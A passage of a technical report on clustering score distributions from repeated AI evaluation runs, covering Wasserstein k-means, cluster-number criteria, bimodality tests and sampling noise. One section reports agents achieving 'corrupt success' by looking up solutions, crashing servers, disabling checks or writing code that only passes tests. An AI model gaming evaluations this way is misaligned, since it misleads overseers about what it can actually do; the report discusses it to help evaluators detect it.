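This argument requires the centre to match the distance. If an evaluator uses W1 in step 2, the matching centre takes the median of the members' scores at each rank instead of the mean. This is the only centre for which Horvath and colleagues give an explicit formula. On pass/fail tasks, it has the advantage that it can avoid impossible scores. For three configurations with pass rates of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the W1 centre is a pass rate of 0.7. But the W1 centre is not always unique. For pass rates of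 0.2 and 0.8 alone, any score from 0 to 1 works equally well for the middle 60% of runs.

### Why ordinary k-means software is enough

For single-number scores, an evaluator needs no special software. *Generalized Wasserstein Barycenters* (2024) states that replacing each distribution with its quantile function preserves every W2 distance. The barycenter's quantile function is the ordinary average of the distributions' quantile functions. Both steps of Wasserstein k-means are therefore the same as those of ordinary k-means applied to the quantile functions.

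An evaluator can sample each configuration's quantile function at, for example, 100 evenly spaced fractions and run any k-means program on the resulting lists of 100 numbers. If all the configurations have the same number of runs, their sorted scores can be used as the lists, and the result is exact. This method does not work when each output is a point in several dimensions, such as a numerical representation of text.

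If an evaluator runs k-means on the heights of histogram bars, each centre is the average of its group's histograms, which is the mixture of the group's members. Jukiewicz clustered models this way, using their numbers of 0s, 0.5s and 1s. The two methods differ only in whether k-means is run on histograms or quantile functions, but this affects both which distributions count as close and what the centres look like.

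### The four profiles

The four profiles (Steady, Uniform, Split and Rare failure) are few enough to check every partition. For each number of groups, the table gives the best and second-best partitions, with the total squared W2 distance from the profiles to their groups' barycenters.

| Groups | Best partition | Total | Second-best partition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four together | 0.185 | – | – |
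| 2 | Steady with Rare failure; Split with Uniform | 0.048 | Steady with Rare failure and Uniform; Split alone | 0.056 |
| 3 | Steady with Rare failure; Split alone; Uniform alone | 0.007 | Uniform with Rare failure; Steady alone; Split alone | 0.036 |
| 4 | each alone | 0 | – | – |

Steady and Rare failure stay in the same group until every profile has its own. Their barycenter scores 0.25 in 5% of runs and about 0.513 in the rest, so it does not show the outright failures. The barycenter of Split and Uniform spreads half its probability evenly between 0 and 0.25 and the other half evenly between 0.75 and 1. It has no probability between 0.25 and 0.75, although half of Uniform's runs score in that range.

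With two groups, there are six possible pairs of starting centres, and not all lead to the best partition. If the algorithm starts from Split and Uniform, Steady and Rare failure join Uniform because they are closer to it than to Split. The barycenter of these three is closer to each of them than Split is, so no distribution changes group in the next round and the algorithm stops at the second-best partition. Starting from Split and Rare failure ends the same way. The algorithm reaches the best partition from the three starting pairs that leave out Split.

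The remaining pair, Steady and Split, is also the one the farthest-apart rule would select. Uniform is equally far from both, so the outcome depends on how the program breaks the tie. An evaluator therefore needs several restarts, as with ordinary k-means.

In this example, ordinary k-means on the four standard deviations gives the same best partitions into two and three groups as k-means on the whole distributions.

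### A test against clustering on moments

Horvath and colleagues compared Wasserstein k-means with a simpler method on simulated data, for which they knew the correct grouping. They simulated 20 years of hourly market prices that were calm except for ten turbulent periods of half a year each. They cut the series into overlapping windows of about a week, and the 35 or so hourly returns in each window formed one distribution. The algorithms sorted the windows into two groups without labels showing which were turbulent.

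The simpler method clustered the windows by their moments, which are the average return, the average squared return, the average cubed return, and so on. Horvath and colleagues rescaled each moment to have the same variance across windows and then ran ordinary k-means. They also tried a hidden Markov model, in which the market switches between unseen states, and used it to estimate the state at each hour.

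In the first experiment, returns were normally distributed, with a volatility of 20% a year in calm periods and 30% in turbulent ones. The second experiment added jumps, with about five small ones a year in calm periods and about ten larger, mostly downward ones a year in turbulent periods. The table gives the average accuracy over 50 simulations.

| Returns | Method | All periods | Turbulent periods | Calm periods |
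|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Wasserstein k-means | 90.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Normal | k-means on moments | 93.2% | 74.8% | 99.4% |
| Normal | Hidden Markov model | 58.2% | 41.5% | 63.7% |
| With jumps | Wasserstein k-means | 91.3% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| With jumps | k-means on moments | 66.6% | 27.3% | 79.8% |
| With jumps | Hidden Markov model | 75.1% | 0.7% | 99.9% |

Turbulent periods make up a quarter of the 20 years, so a method that labels every hour calm is right 75% of the time. The hidden Markov model did almost exactly this on the data with jumps. Clustering on moments did worse.

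On normal data, clustering on moments had the higher overall accuracy, as expected, because the mean and variance completely determine a normal distribution. Its lead of 2.6 percentage points is smaller than the 5.8-point margin that Horvath and colleagues report for the Wasserstein result. Wasserstein k-means found more of the turbulent hours, so an analyst who cares most about catching turbulence might prefer it even on normal data, despite its additional false alarms.

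Jumps distort the moments because moments raise returns to powers, so a return ten times the usual size counts ten thousand times as much in the fourth moment. A few windows with large jumps then lie far from all the others, and k-means tends to put them in their own cluster. With about ten jumps a year, only about one turbulent week in five contains a jump, so most turbulent windows are grouped with the calm ones.

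A jump affects the Wasserstein distance much less. One return out of 35 occupies one thirty-fifth of the quantile function, and its contribution to W1 grows only in proportion to its size. The W1 centre is even more robust, because an extreme value has little effect on the median at each rank unless about half the group's members have one.

This result applies only partly to AI evaluations. If scores lie between 0 and 1, their powers do too, so a single run out of 35 can change any raw moment by at most one thirty-fifth. Clustering on moments would probably hold up much better on such scores than it did on market returns. The comparison is more relevant to measurements with no upper limit, such as a run's cost or duration. Computing time is not a reason to choose one method over the other, since both took two seconds or less per simulation.

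Horvath and colleagues also clustered hourly returns from 2005 to 2020 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Both methods picked out the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Only Wasserstein k-means picked out the eurozone debt crisis of 2010, the downgrade of US government debt in 2011 and the Chinese stock market crash of 2015–16.

But the average silhouette score was 0.80 for clustering on moments and only 0.51 for Wasserstein k-means, and clustering on moments also scored better on two other standard measures of cluster quality. Horvath and colleagues object that these scores are not comparable, because each method computes them with its own distances. A small group of extreme outliers also gets a high silhouette score just by being far from everything else. By their preferred measure, maximum mean discrepancy, the members of each group were more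 alike under Wasserstein k-means, although the two groups were farther apart under clustering on moments. The simulations are stronger evidence than this comparison, because nobody knows the correct grouping of real market data.

### Choosing the number of groups

K-means returns k groups whether or not the data contain any. The total squared distance doesn't help in choosing k, because the best achievable total falls as k rises and reaches zero when every distribution has its own group, as it does for the four profiles. Horvath and colleagues write that for k-means to give suitable groups, the data must contain k groups that are roughly round and similar in size and spread. A benchmark on which three of forty configurations behave oddly violates the condition on size.

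A common way to choose k is to try several values and keep the one with the highest average silhouette score. With W2 distances, the four profiles average 0.45 for two groups and 0.29 for three, if a profile alone in its group counts as zero, so this method would choose two. In the two-group partition, Uniform's score is slightly negative because it is a little closer on average to Steady and Rare failure than to Split, the other profile in its group.

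A high silhouette score does not prove that groups exist. If each of a hundred configurations gets the same score on every run, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the configurations form no groups. K-means with k = 2 still splits them in half at 0.5, and the average silhouette score is about 0.6, higher than for the four profiles.

Xu and Yao (2026), in *Relative Wasserstein Spatial Depth for Cluster Number Selection in Distributional Data*, propose a criterion that depends less on distances. It measures how deep inside a group a distribution lies. From the distribution, draw an arrow towards every member of the group and give each arrow a length of 1. If the distribution is in the middle, the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel out. If it is at the edge, they point the same way. The depth is 1 minus the length of the average arrow. For single-number scores, the depth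 of distribution $A$ in group $G$ is

$$D(A;G)=1-\left(\int_0^1\left[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{B\in G}\frac{Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)}{W_2(A,B)}\right]^2du\right)^{1/2}$$

where $|G|$ is the number of members and any term with a distance of zero counts as zero. Suppose three configurations always score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The middle one has a depth of 1, and each of the others has a depth of one third. Moving the highest score from 0.6 to 0.9 changes none of the depths, because only the directions of the arrows matter.

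The relative depth of a distribution is its depth in its own group minus its greatest depth in any other group. Xu and Yao run Wasserstein k-means for each candidate k and choose the value with the highest average relative depth. They tested this criterion on five difficult kinds of simulated data, with 200 distributions in each group and 50 points from each distribution. Their method gave the right number of groups in all five. The silhouette score failed in four, and the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within groups to the distance between their centres, failed in three.

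One of these simulations resembles the problem of configurations with equal means. All the distributions had the same centre, and the three groups differed only in spread, with typical standard deviations of 0.2, 1.2 and 5.2. The silhouette score indicated two groups, because the most spread-out distributions were so far from the rest that the difference between the other two groups hardly affected the score. Relative depth and the Davies–Bouldin index both indicated three. In another simulation, two groups lay close together and a third was far away. Using the silhouette score merged the two close groups, while using relative depth kept them separate.

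The margins were small, however. In the simulation with different spreads, the average relative depth was 0.365 for three groups and 0.360 for two. Xu and Yao prove that replacing one distribution while keeping the groups fixed can change this average by at most 6 divided by the size of the smallest group. This bound is 0.03 for groups of 200 but 0.6 for groups of ten, so it is of little use to an evaluator with a few dozen configurations. By contrast, replacing one distribution can lower the average silhouette score by more than 0.5 even in large samples.

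On real data, relative depth gave mixed but favourable results. Xu and Yao treated images of handwritten digits as distributions of brightness. With three different digits, relative depth gave three groups, the silhouette score six and the Davies–Bouldin index four. With five digits, relative depth and the silhouette score both gave five groups, but the relative depth values for five and four groups differed by only 0.0001. On bone marrow samples from 20 healthy people and 30 leukaemia patients, relative depth and the silhouette score both gave two groups, and the Davies–Bouldin index gave six.

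Relative depth fails when a group's members form a ring with none near the middle. In two such simulations, each with three groups, it chose six groups in one and two in the other, while the older measures chose three both times. Xu and Yao advise checking the depth of each distribution in its own group and distrusting the result if all the depths are low. When the groups were compact and well separated, all three measures chose the right number every time, even when the individual distributions were bimodal.

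None of the three measures can be used to detect that there are no groups, because each requires at least two to compare. An evaluator who relies on relative depth or the silhouette score therefore assumes that at least two groups exist. An alternative, the gap statistic, compares the clustering with what one would expect from data without groups. Xu and Yao left it out of their tests because it requires a model of ungrouped distributions, which is hard to choose.

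### Groups with the same barycenter

K-means describes each group only by its centre, so it cannot separate groups with the same centre. For example, the configurations in one family might differ mainly in their average score, and those in another mainly in their consistency, but both families could have the same barycenter. In *Wasserstein k-Centers Clustering for Distributional Data*, Okano and Imaizumi address this by describing each group using both its barycenter and the main ways its members differ from it.

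The algorithm finds the directions along which the distributions in each group vary most, using a version of principal component analysis that keeps every approximation a valid distribution. It represents each group by a line through the group's barycenter, or by a higher-dimensional surface if one direction is not enough. It assigns each distribution to the group whose line is closest, recomputes the barycenters and lines, and repeats until no distribution changes group. When computing the lines to compare a distribution with, the algorithm leaves that distribution out, because otherwise a small group's line would tilt towards it.

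For instance, suppose both families have a barycenter with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new configuration has the same shape and standard deviation but a mean of 0.6. It is 0.1 from both barycenters, so the distances used by k-means don't determine which family it belongs to. The k-centres method assigns it to the family that varies in its mean, because it lies exactly on that family's line and 0.1 from the other's.

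The method's accuracy depends on how well those directions separate the groups. For two groups with the same barycenter, Okano and Imaizumi derive the probability of a correct assignment under simplifying assumptions. If a group varies equally along its own main direction and the other group's, the probability is one half, no better than guessing. It rises to about 80% if the variance along the group's own direction is nine times as large.

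Okano and Imaizumi compared the k-centres method with Wasserstein k-means in seven simulations, with 50 distributions in each group and 2,000 samples from each distribution. When two groups had the same barycenter, k-centres classified 78.3% of the distributions correctly and k-means 70.1%. When three groups differed in both barycenter and direction, k-centres classified 95.8% correctly and k-means 86.3%. In two of the other simulations, the methods were almost equally accurate.

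K-means outperformed the k-centres method in one simulation, by 68.4% to 61.6%. The two groups varied along the same direction, and their barycenters also differed along it, so the groups' lines coincided and distance to the line could not distinguish them. AI evaluations could easily produce such data. If one group of configurations is stronger on average than another, and the configurations within each group also differ mainly in strength, the k-centres method discards the difference that separates the groups.

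The k-centres method outperformed Wasserstein k-means on a real dataset with known groups. Okano and Imaizumi took the age distributions of men and women in 42 Austrian districts, 84 distributions in all, and used each algorithm to split them into two groups without the sex labels. The k-centres method grouped 92.8% of the distributions correctly by sex, compared with 79.7% for Wasserstein k-means.

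The extra detail requires more data. The algorithm needs at least three members in a group to compute a line for one member with that member left out, so it cannot run on the four profiles. An evaluator would need many configurations in each group to estimate how they vary. The simulations also use 2,000 samples per distribution, far more than the five repeats common in AI evaluations.

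## Whether a cluster reveals split or rare behaviour

An evaluator might use clustering to look for AI systems that switch between two ways of acting. This relies on three claims: the score distributions fall into groups, the centre of one group has two peaks, and those peaks correspond to two behaviours, such as solving a task and giving up on it. The first claim is uncertain because k-means divides any data into groups. The other two can be false even when the groups are real.

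### Clusters, peaks and behaviours

The number of clusters doesn't show how many behaviours there are, because each cluster groups whole distributions, and a single distribution can have several peaks that may reflect different behaviours. Suppose ten configurations score either 0.2 or 0.9 on each run. Five get the low score in 30% of runs and the other five in 70%. K-means with two groups separates the two sets perfectly, but all ten configurations may be doing the same two things in different proportions.

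Two peaks in a distribution that pools many tasks may only mean that some tasks are easy and others are hard. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. A histogram of a model's pass rates per problem therefore has one peak at 0 and another at 1. Differences between problems accounted for 74% of the variance in results for the median model. The models ran at a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably produce more mixed results on the same problem.

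The same two-peaked pattern appears in systems that have no run-to-run variation. In *Beyond the Mean*, Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues (2026) measured an image classifier's error on each picture as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. On two standard image collections, the errors had one peak for easy pictures and another for hard ones. Of the seven image collections in the study, four gave two peaks and three gave one, so the number of peaks depends on the test as well as the system. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) counted how many language models in a group judged each item correctly, and found that the counts had a peak at each end of the range.

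An evaluator can rule out this explanation by clustering distributions that each come from repeated runs of one task, scored by one judge. The marking scheme could still produce two peaks. For example, if a program that doesn't compile scores 0 and any other program scores at least 0.6, a single typing error can move a run from one peak to the other.

Psychologists have long inferred two mental processes from two peaks in people's responses. Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, checked the idea on data whose answer they knew. Participants classified faces by moving a mouse towards a button marked "male" or "female". In one experiment, the buttons swapped sides in half of the trials as soon as the mouse moved, so participants had to change course. The distribution of path curvature had two clear peaks in that experiment, and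 only one in experiments where the buttons stayed put. This shows that two sufficiently different behaviours produce two peaks. An evaluator has to infer behaviours from peaks, and the experiment does not support that reverse inference.

Two behaviours can also produce only one peak. If two equally common behaviours have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, their combined distribution has a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that, even with 31,000 simulated points, a standard test for multiple peaks gave consistently significant results only once the means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart.

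Worse, different behaviours can earn exactly the same score. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for tasks that an agent completes by violating rules. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found several examples in the logs of its own agent tests. In cybersecurity exercises, models looked up published solutions or crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. In coding tests, they disabled checks or wrote code that worked only for the test cases. Such runs can fall in the same peak of the score distribution as legitimate successes. Low scores can also have different causes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tools as well as distinctive failures by the models.

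The evaluator therefore has to read transcripts before calling a peak a behavioural mode. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. It built a tool that uses a language model to search the logs, and its staff then reviewed each reported case of successful cheating. Clustering can help the evaluator choose which transcripts to read first, but it can't detect cheating that produces scores similar to the rest.

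### How a barycenter can hide or create peaks

A group's barycenter may not have two peaks even when every member does. In the earlier pass-rate example, it put most of its probability on a score that no run received. In a larger group, the peaks can disappear. If many configurations always score either 0.2 or 0.9, and their shares of low scores range evenly from 0 to 100%, their barycenter is uniform between 0.2 and 0.9. The mixture still has half of its runs at each score. Minimising squared distance causes similar problems elsewhere. Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues report that models trained with squared error to predict a picture's difficulty tended to predict a middling difficulty that few pictures had.

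A barycenter can also have two peaks when none of its members does. In one configuration, 30% of runs score exactly 0 and the rest spread evenly from 0 to 0.7. In another, 30% of runs score exactly 1 and the rest spread evenly from 0.3 to 1. Each has one peak, but their barycenter has 60% of its probability in two dense bands, from 0.15 to 0.30 and from 0.70 to 0.85. Scores between the bands are half as dense.

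These two configurations have very different means, 0.245 and 0.755, so ordinary clustering would probably separate them. But if an evaluator first subtracts the means to focus on spread and shape, the W2 distance between the configurations is only 0.10, less than half of either one's standard deviation. They could easily end up in the same group, and its centre would appear split even though neither configuration is.

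The grouping can be right even when a cluster's centre is misleading. Zhuang, Chen and Yang (2022) explain in *Wasserstein K-means for clustering probability distributions* that, for single-number scores, grouping distributions by their distances to barycenters is equivalent to grouping them by their distances to one another. The barycenter is a convenient way to calculate the groups, but the evaluator can describe them with something else.

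The mixture is an alternative to the barycenter, but it too can have two peaks when no member does. The best check is to draw the members' quantile functions on one plot, where a nearly flat stretch marks a peak and a steep rise marks a gap between peaks. If the members share two behaviours but differ in how often each occurs, their curves have flat stretches at the same two heights and jump between them at different fractions. If each member has only one peak, at a different score, each curve has one flat stretch, at a different height, and no jump. Showing the member closest to the barycenter also helps, because its scores all come from real runs.

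### Why rare failures hardly affect the distance

Suppose a configuration always gets the same score, and a second one is identical except that a fraction $e$ of its runs score lower by $D$. Then

$$W_1 = eD, \qquad W_2^2 = eD^2, \qquad W_2 = D\sqrt{e}$$

If the score of one run in a thousand falls from 1 to 0, the W2 distance is 0.032. Lowering every run's score by 0.032 would give the same distance, so a clustering based on W2 gives a rare severe failure no more weight than a slight general decline.

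The same calculation explains why the Rare failure profile joins Steady. The failures contribute $0.05 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0125$ to squared W2, and the small differences in the other runs contribute 0.0007. The failures account for 95% of the squared distance, but the W2 of 0.115 is small compared with the distance of 0.5 between Steady and Split.

Failures are even harder to see in a configuration whose scores already vary widely. There, $eD^2$ (with $D^2$ averaged over the failed runs) is only an upper limit on the squared distance, because the optimal transport plan can move many runs a little instead of a few runs a long way. Suppose 5% of Uniform's runs, chosen at random, fall to 0. Moving only those runs would give a squared distance of 0.0167. The optimal plan gives 0.0008, one twentieth as much, so W2 is only 0.029.

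An evaluator concerned with safety may want the reverse of this ordering. An agent that deletes a user's files in 5% of runs may be less acceptable than one whose work is consistently mediocre. Three obvious changes would make the clustering more sensitive to such failures.

Rare events count for more as the order $p$ of the Wasserstein distance rises from 2, because the distance in the simple case above becomes $e^{1/p}D$. The table shows the effect on the profiles.

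| Order $p$ | Rare failure to Steady | Rare failure to Uniform | Split to Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.227 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.267 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.314 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.371 | 0.372 | 0.500 |
| Limit as $p$ grows | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.500 |

A high order is a poor remedy, because even at $p = 10$ Rare failure is still slightly closer to Steady than to Uniform. The distance is also very sensitive to occasional faults at that order. If a server fault makes one run in a hundred fall by $D$, the distance between the scores with and without the fault is $0.63D$. For orders above 2, the cluster's centre also moves from the average of its members' quantiles towards the midpoint of their extremes, so ordinary k-means software no longer gives the right answer.

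An evaluator can cluster only the lower quantiles by keeping the part of each quantile function below, say, $u = 0.05$ and running ordinary k-means on it. Over this range, Rare failure and Split are both 0, Uniform rises only to 0.05, and Steady is 0.5. With two clusters, k-means would then separate Steady from the other three. But the method no longer distinguishes a configuration that fails in 5% of runs from one that fails in half of them. The result also depends on the cutoff, because a configuration that fails in 1% of runs has zeros in only a fifth of this range and would still be closer to Steady than to Split.

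Suppose the evaluator weights scores by harm and gives an outright failure −4 instead of 0, so that one failure cancels four perfect runs. The best partition into three groups then puts Steady with Uniform and leaves Rare failure and Split each on their own. But the means already separate these groups, at 0.5 for Steady and Uniform, 0.3 for Rare failure and −1.5 for Split. Weighting by harm is the most defensible of the three remedies because the evaluator has to state how bad a failure is, but it also removes much of the reason for clustering. It can't help with a harmful action that earned full marks unless someone first identifies the action in the transcript.

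### More direct tools

Several established tools measure a split or a bad tail directly, and most of them can be applied to one configuration at a time.

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. The cumulative curve of a distribution with one peak gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed cumulative curve and the closest curve of this shape. To judge whether a dip is significant, the evaluator compares it with the dips of many samples of the same size drawn from a uniform distribution. The uniform distribution itself has a dip of zero, but it is as close to having two peaks as a single-peaked distribution can be.

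If scores form two narrow, well-separated peaks, the dip is about half the share of runs in the smaller peak, however far apart the peaks are. It is 0.25 for Split, the largest value possible, and 0.025 for Rare failure. The test is useless on a single pass/fail task, because the dip then depends only on the pass rate and reaches the same maximum at a pass rate of 0.5.

The dip test's main strength is that it rarely gives false alarms. Freeman and Dale simulated samples of 250 to 2,000 values, and the test never found two peaks in a sample from a single group. But it can easily miss a small second group. In their normally distributed samples, a group containing 5% of the values had to lie about seven standard deviations from the rest before the test detected it, compared with about three for a group containing half of them.

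With very large samples, the dip test has the opposite problem, since even a trivial bump becomes significant. The dip also shrinks as the sample grows, so values from samples of different sizes are not comparable. *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) addresses this by subtracting the average dip of uniform samples of the same size and dividing by the standard deviation of those dips, so that one threshold works for all sample sizes. On more than 88,000 distributions of opinions, the standardized test almost always agreed with the ordinary one.

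The standardised value measures the strength of the evidence for a split, not the size of the split. When a distribution really has two peaks, the value given by Di Martino and colleagues' formula grows with the square root of the sample size. This matters to an evaluator with hundreds of configurations and unequal numbers of runs, because 400 runs of a configuration would give about twice the value that 100 runs give.

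The bimodality coefficient is a quicker alternative to the dip test, calculated from a distribution's skewness and the weight of its tails. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) show in *Good things peak in pairs* that it can wrongly indicate two peaks when a skewed distribution has only one. They advise using both and looking at the distribution itself if the results disagree.

A mixture model treats the scores as coming from several overlapping groups, usually with normal distributions, and estimates each group's mean, spread and share of the runs. It can detect two groups that overlap too much to form two peaks. It also estimates the probability that each run belongs to each group, which the evaluator can use to choose transcripts to compare.

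The weakness is in deciding how many groups there are. Freeman and Dale compared models with one and two normal groups using Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-group model scored better in 81% of the samples that came from one group. They had made four fifths of those samples non-normal, which probably explains most of the errors. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015) points out that two normal curves generally fit a single skewed group better than one does. AI evaluation scores often pile up near 0 or 1, so an evaluator should expect the same errors and choose components that suit a bounded scale.

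**The beta-binomial model.** This model is for pass/fail results, and it tests whether the number of passes varies more than it would if every run had the same chance of passing. An ordinary binomial model gives each set of $n$ runs one fixed pass rate $p$. The beta-binomial model lets the pass rate differ from set to set around an average of $p$. A concentration parameter $\kappa$ controls how much it differs, and the variance of the number of passes $y$ is

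$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=np(1-p)\,\frac{\kappa+n}{\kappa+1}$$

When $\kappa$ is very large, the variance is close to the binomial variance. When $\kappa$ is small, the runs in a set tend to agree. If $\kappa p$ and $\kappa(1-p)$ are both below 1, the distribution of pass rates has peaks at 0 and 1.

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs, and it passed all five runs on 47.5% of the problems. If it had the same chance of passing on every problem, it would pass all five runs on only about 8% of them. The beta-binomial model, with a fitted $\kappa$ of 0.28, predicts about 50%.

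In that case, much of the extra variation comes from differences in difficulty. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty separately and use $\kappa$ for the remaining variation. On a mathematics competition and a test of tool use, their model fitted the results much better than a binomial model did. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the binomial model substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover known software security flaws, applied a similar model to sets of four runs and also found that it predicted the results much better.

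But overdispersion of this kind does not show that an agent switches between two behaviours. A model may be unusually good at one task for reasons that its general ability and the task's difficulty don't capture. Its runs on that task will then agree more than the binomial model predicts, even if each is an independent attempt with the same chance of success. With only one set of runs for each model and task, this looks the same as a pass rate that changes from one batch of runs to the next.

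The beta-binomial model is most useful for estimating uncertainty accurately, including when judges repeat their ratings. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the binomial model's uncertainty intervals on one benchmark were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial model's. The binomial model also underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, while the beta-binomial model did so in 26.

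**Lower quantiles and expected shortfall.** To find out how bad the worst runs are, an evaluator can read a low quantile such as $Q(0.1)$. This can miss a rare failure completely, because for Rare failure $Q(0.1)$ is 0.526, higher than Steady's. Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, is safer. It is the average score over the worst fraction $a$ of runs:

$$\text{ES}_a=\frac{1}{a}\int_0^a Q(u)\,du$$

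The average score over the worst 10% of runs is 0.5 for Steady and 0.263 for Rare failure. This average is easy to explain and reflects both how bad the failures are and how often they occur. However, the evaluator still has to choose the fraction $a$ of worst runs to average, and estimating the average of very rare runs takes many runs.

**Stochastic dominance.** One configuration dominates another if its quantile function is at least as high at every fraction. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then choose it, whatever their attitude to risk. Strict dominance is rare, and it is impossible between two different distributions with the same mean. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, describe an existing measure of how close configuration $X$ comes to dominating configuration $Y$:

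$$\varepsilon=\frac{\int_0^1 \max\left(Q_Y(u)-Q_X(u),\,0\right)^2du}{W_2^2(X,Y)}$$

The ratio is 0 if $X$ dominates $Y$ and 1 if $Y$ dominates $X$. Evaluators can test whether it is below a chosen limit, and researchers have used such tests to compare language models. For Steady against Rare failure, the ratio is 0.05, so Steady comes close to dominating. The ratio compares the two configurations only with each other, so it can show a difference that is too small to affect a clustering.

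A weaker version, second-order dominance, compares expected shortfalls instead of quantiles at every fraction. It suits evaluators who would give up some good runs to avoid bad ones. Steady dominates the other three profiles in this sense. Rioux and colleagues cite a similar test for second-order dominance. Their own method extends first-order dominance to models scored on several measures.

The table applies the direct tools to the four profiles, assuming that the evaluator knows each distribution exactly.

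| Measure | What an evaluator learns | Steady | Uniform | Split | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | Whether there is more than one peak | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| $Q(0.1)$ | The score that 90% of runs reach | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.526 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | The average of the very worst runs | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | The average of a wider set of bad runs | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.263 |
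| Dominance ratio | How close Steady comes to dominating the profile | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Together, the dip and the expected shortfall of the worst 10% distinguish all four, including Steady and Rare failure, which W2 clustering tends to merge.

### Sorting hundreds of distributions

Direct tools also work well on large collections if the evaluator knows what to look for. With 300 configurations, the evaluator can easily rank them by expected shortfall and read transcripts from the worst. Dip tests need more care because, at the usual 5% threshold, they could flag up to 15 of the 300 on average even if none had more than one peak. Dominance tests compare pairs of configurations, and there are 44,850 pairs.

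Clustering is more useful when the evaluator doesn't know in advance which shapes will occur. For example, one group's scores might pile up just above a passing mark, and another's might have three peaks. The evaluator can look at a few plots of quantile functions instead of 300 histograms, then choose a direct test for any pattern that seems important. A sensible alternative is to run k-means on a few summary measures, such as the mean, standard deviation and expected shortfall. This lets the evaluator decide how much weight to give rare failures, but it shows only differences that those measures capture.

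Each member's distance from its group's barycenter can also reveal a rare failure that the grouping hides. If 49 configurations match Steady and one matches Rare failure, the one that matches Rare failure is 0.112 from their barycenter and each of the others is 0.002 from it. Sorting the members by distance, farthest first, therefore puts the rare failure at the top. In real data, ordinary differences in average score could easily be larger than 0.112, so the evaluator should subtract each configuration's mean from its scores before calculating these distances. The evaluator can then start with transcripts of the lowest-scoring runs from the farthest members, and read some from a typical member for comparison.

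## The sampling and calibration the method requires

The distances calculated so far assume that the evaluator knows each score distribution exactly. In practice the evaluator has a limited number of runs, and two sets of runs from the same configuration nearly always differ. The expected distance between two such sets is the noise floor. If the distance between two configurations is no larger than the noise floor, they may well behave identically. The scores also have to mean the same thing for every configuration, which depends on the grading scale and the judge.

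### The noise floor

The noise floor of the Uniform profile has an exact formula, which Bobkov and Ledoux (2020) derive in *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances*. Take two samples of $n$ runs each, which W2 pairs rank by rank. If the score at some rank has variance $v$ from sample to sample, the squared gap between two samples at that rank averages $2v$. For the Uniform profile, the score at rank $k$ has variance $k(n-k+1)/((n+1)^2(n+2))$. Doubling this and averaging over all the ranks gives

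$$\mathbb{E}[W_2^2]=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k(n-k+1)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}=\frac{1}{3(n+1)}$$

With 20 runs in each sample this is 0.016, which corresponds to a W2 distance of about 0.13.

The Split profile is much noisier. Every run scores 0 or 1, so squared W2 is the difference between the two samples' shares of perfect scores. That difference has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2n}$. It is roughly normal, so its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation:

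$$\mathbb{E}[W_2^2]\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}\approx\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 20 runs, the expected squared distance between two samples of this profile is 0.126, eight times the value for Uniform. The table gives the square root of the expected squared distance for each profile.

| Runs per sample | Steady | Uniform | Split | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
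| 5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

These figures are large compared with the true distances between the profiles. Split and Uniform are 0.289 apart, but two 20-run samples of Split typically differ by 0.35. Rare failure is 0.115 from Steady, about as far as two 20-run samples of Rare failure are from each other.

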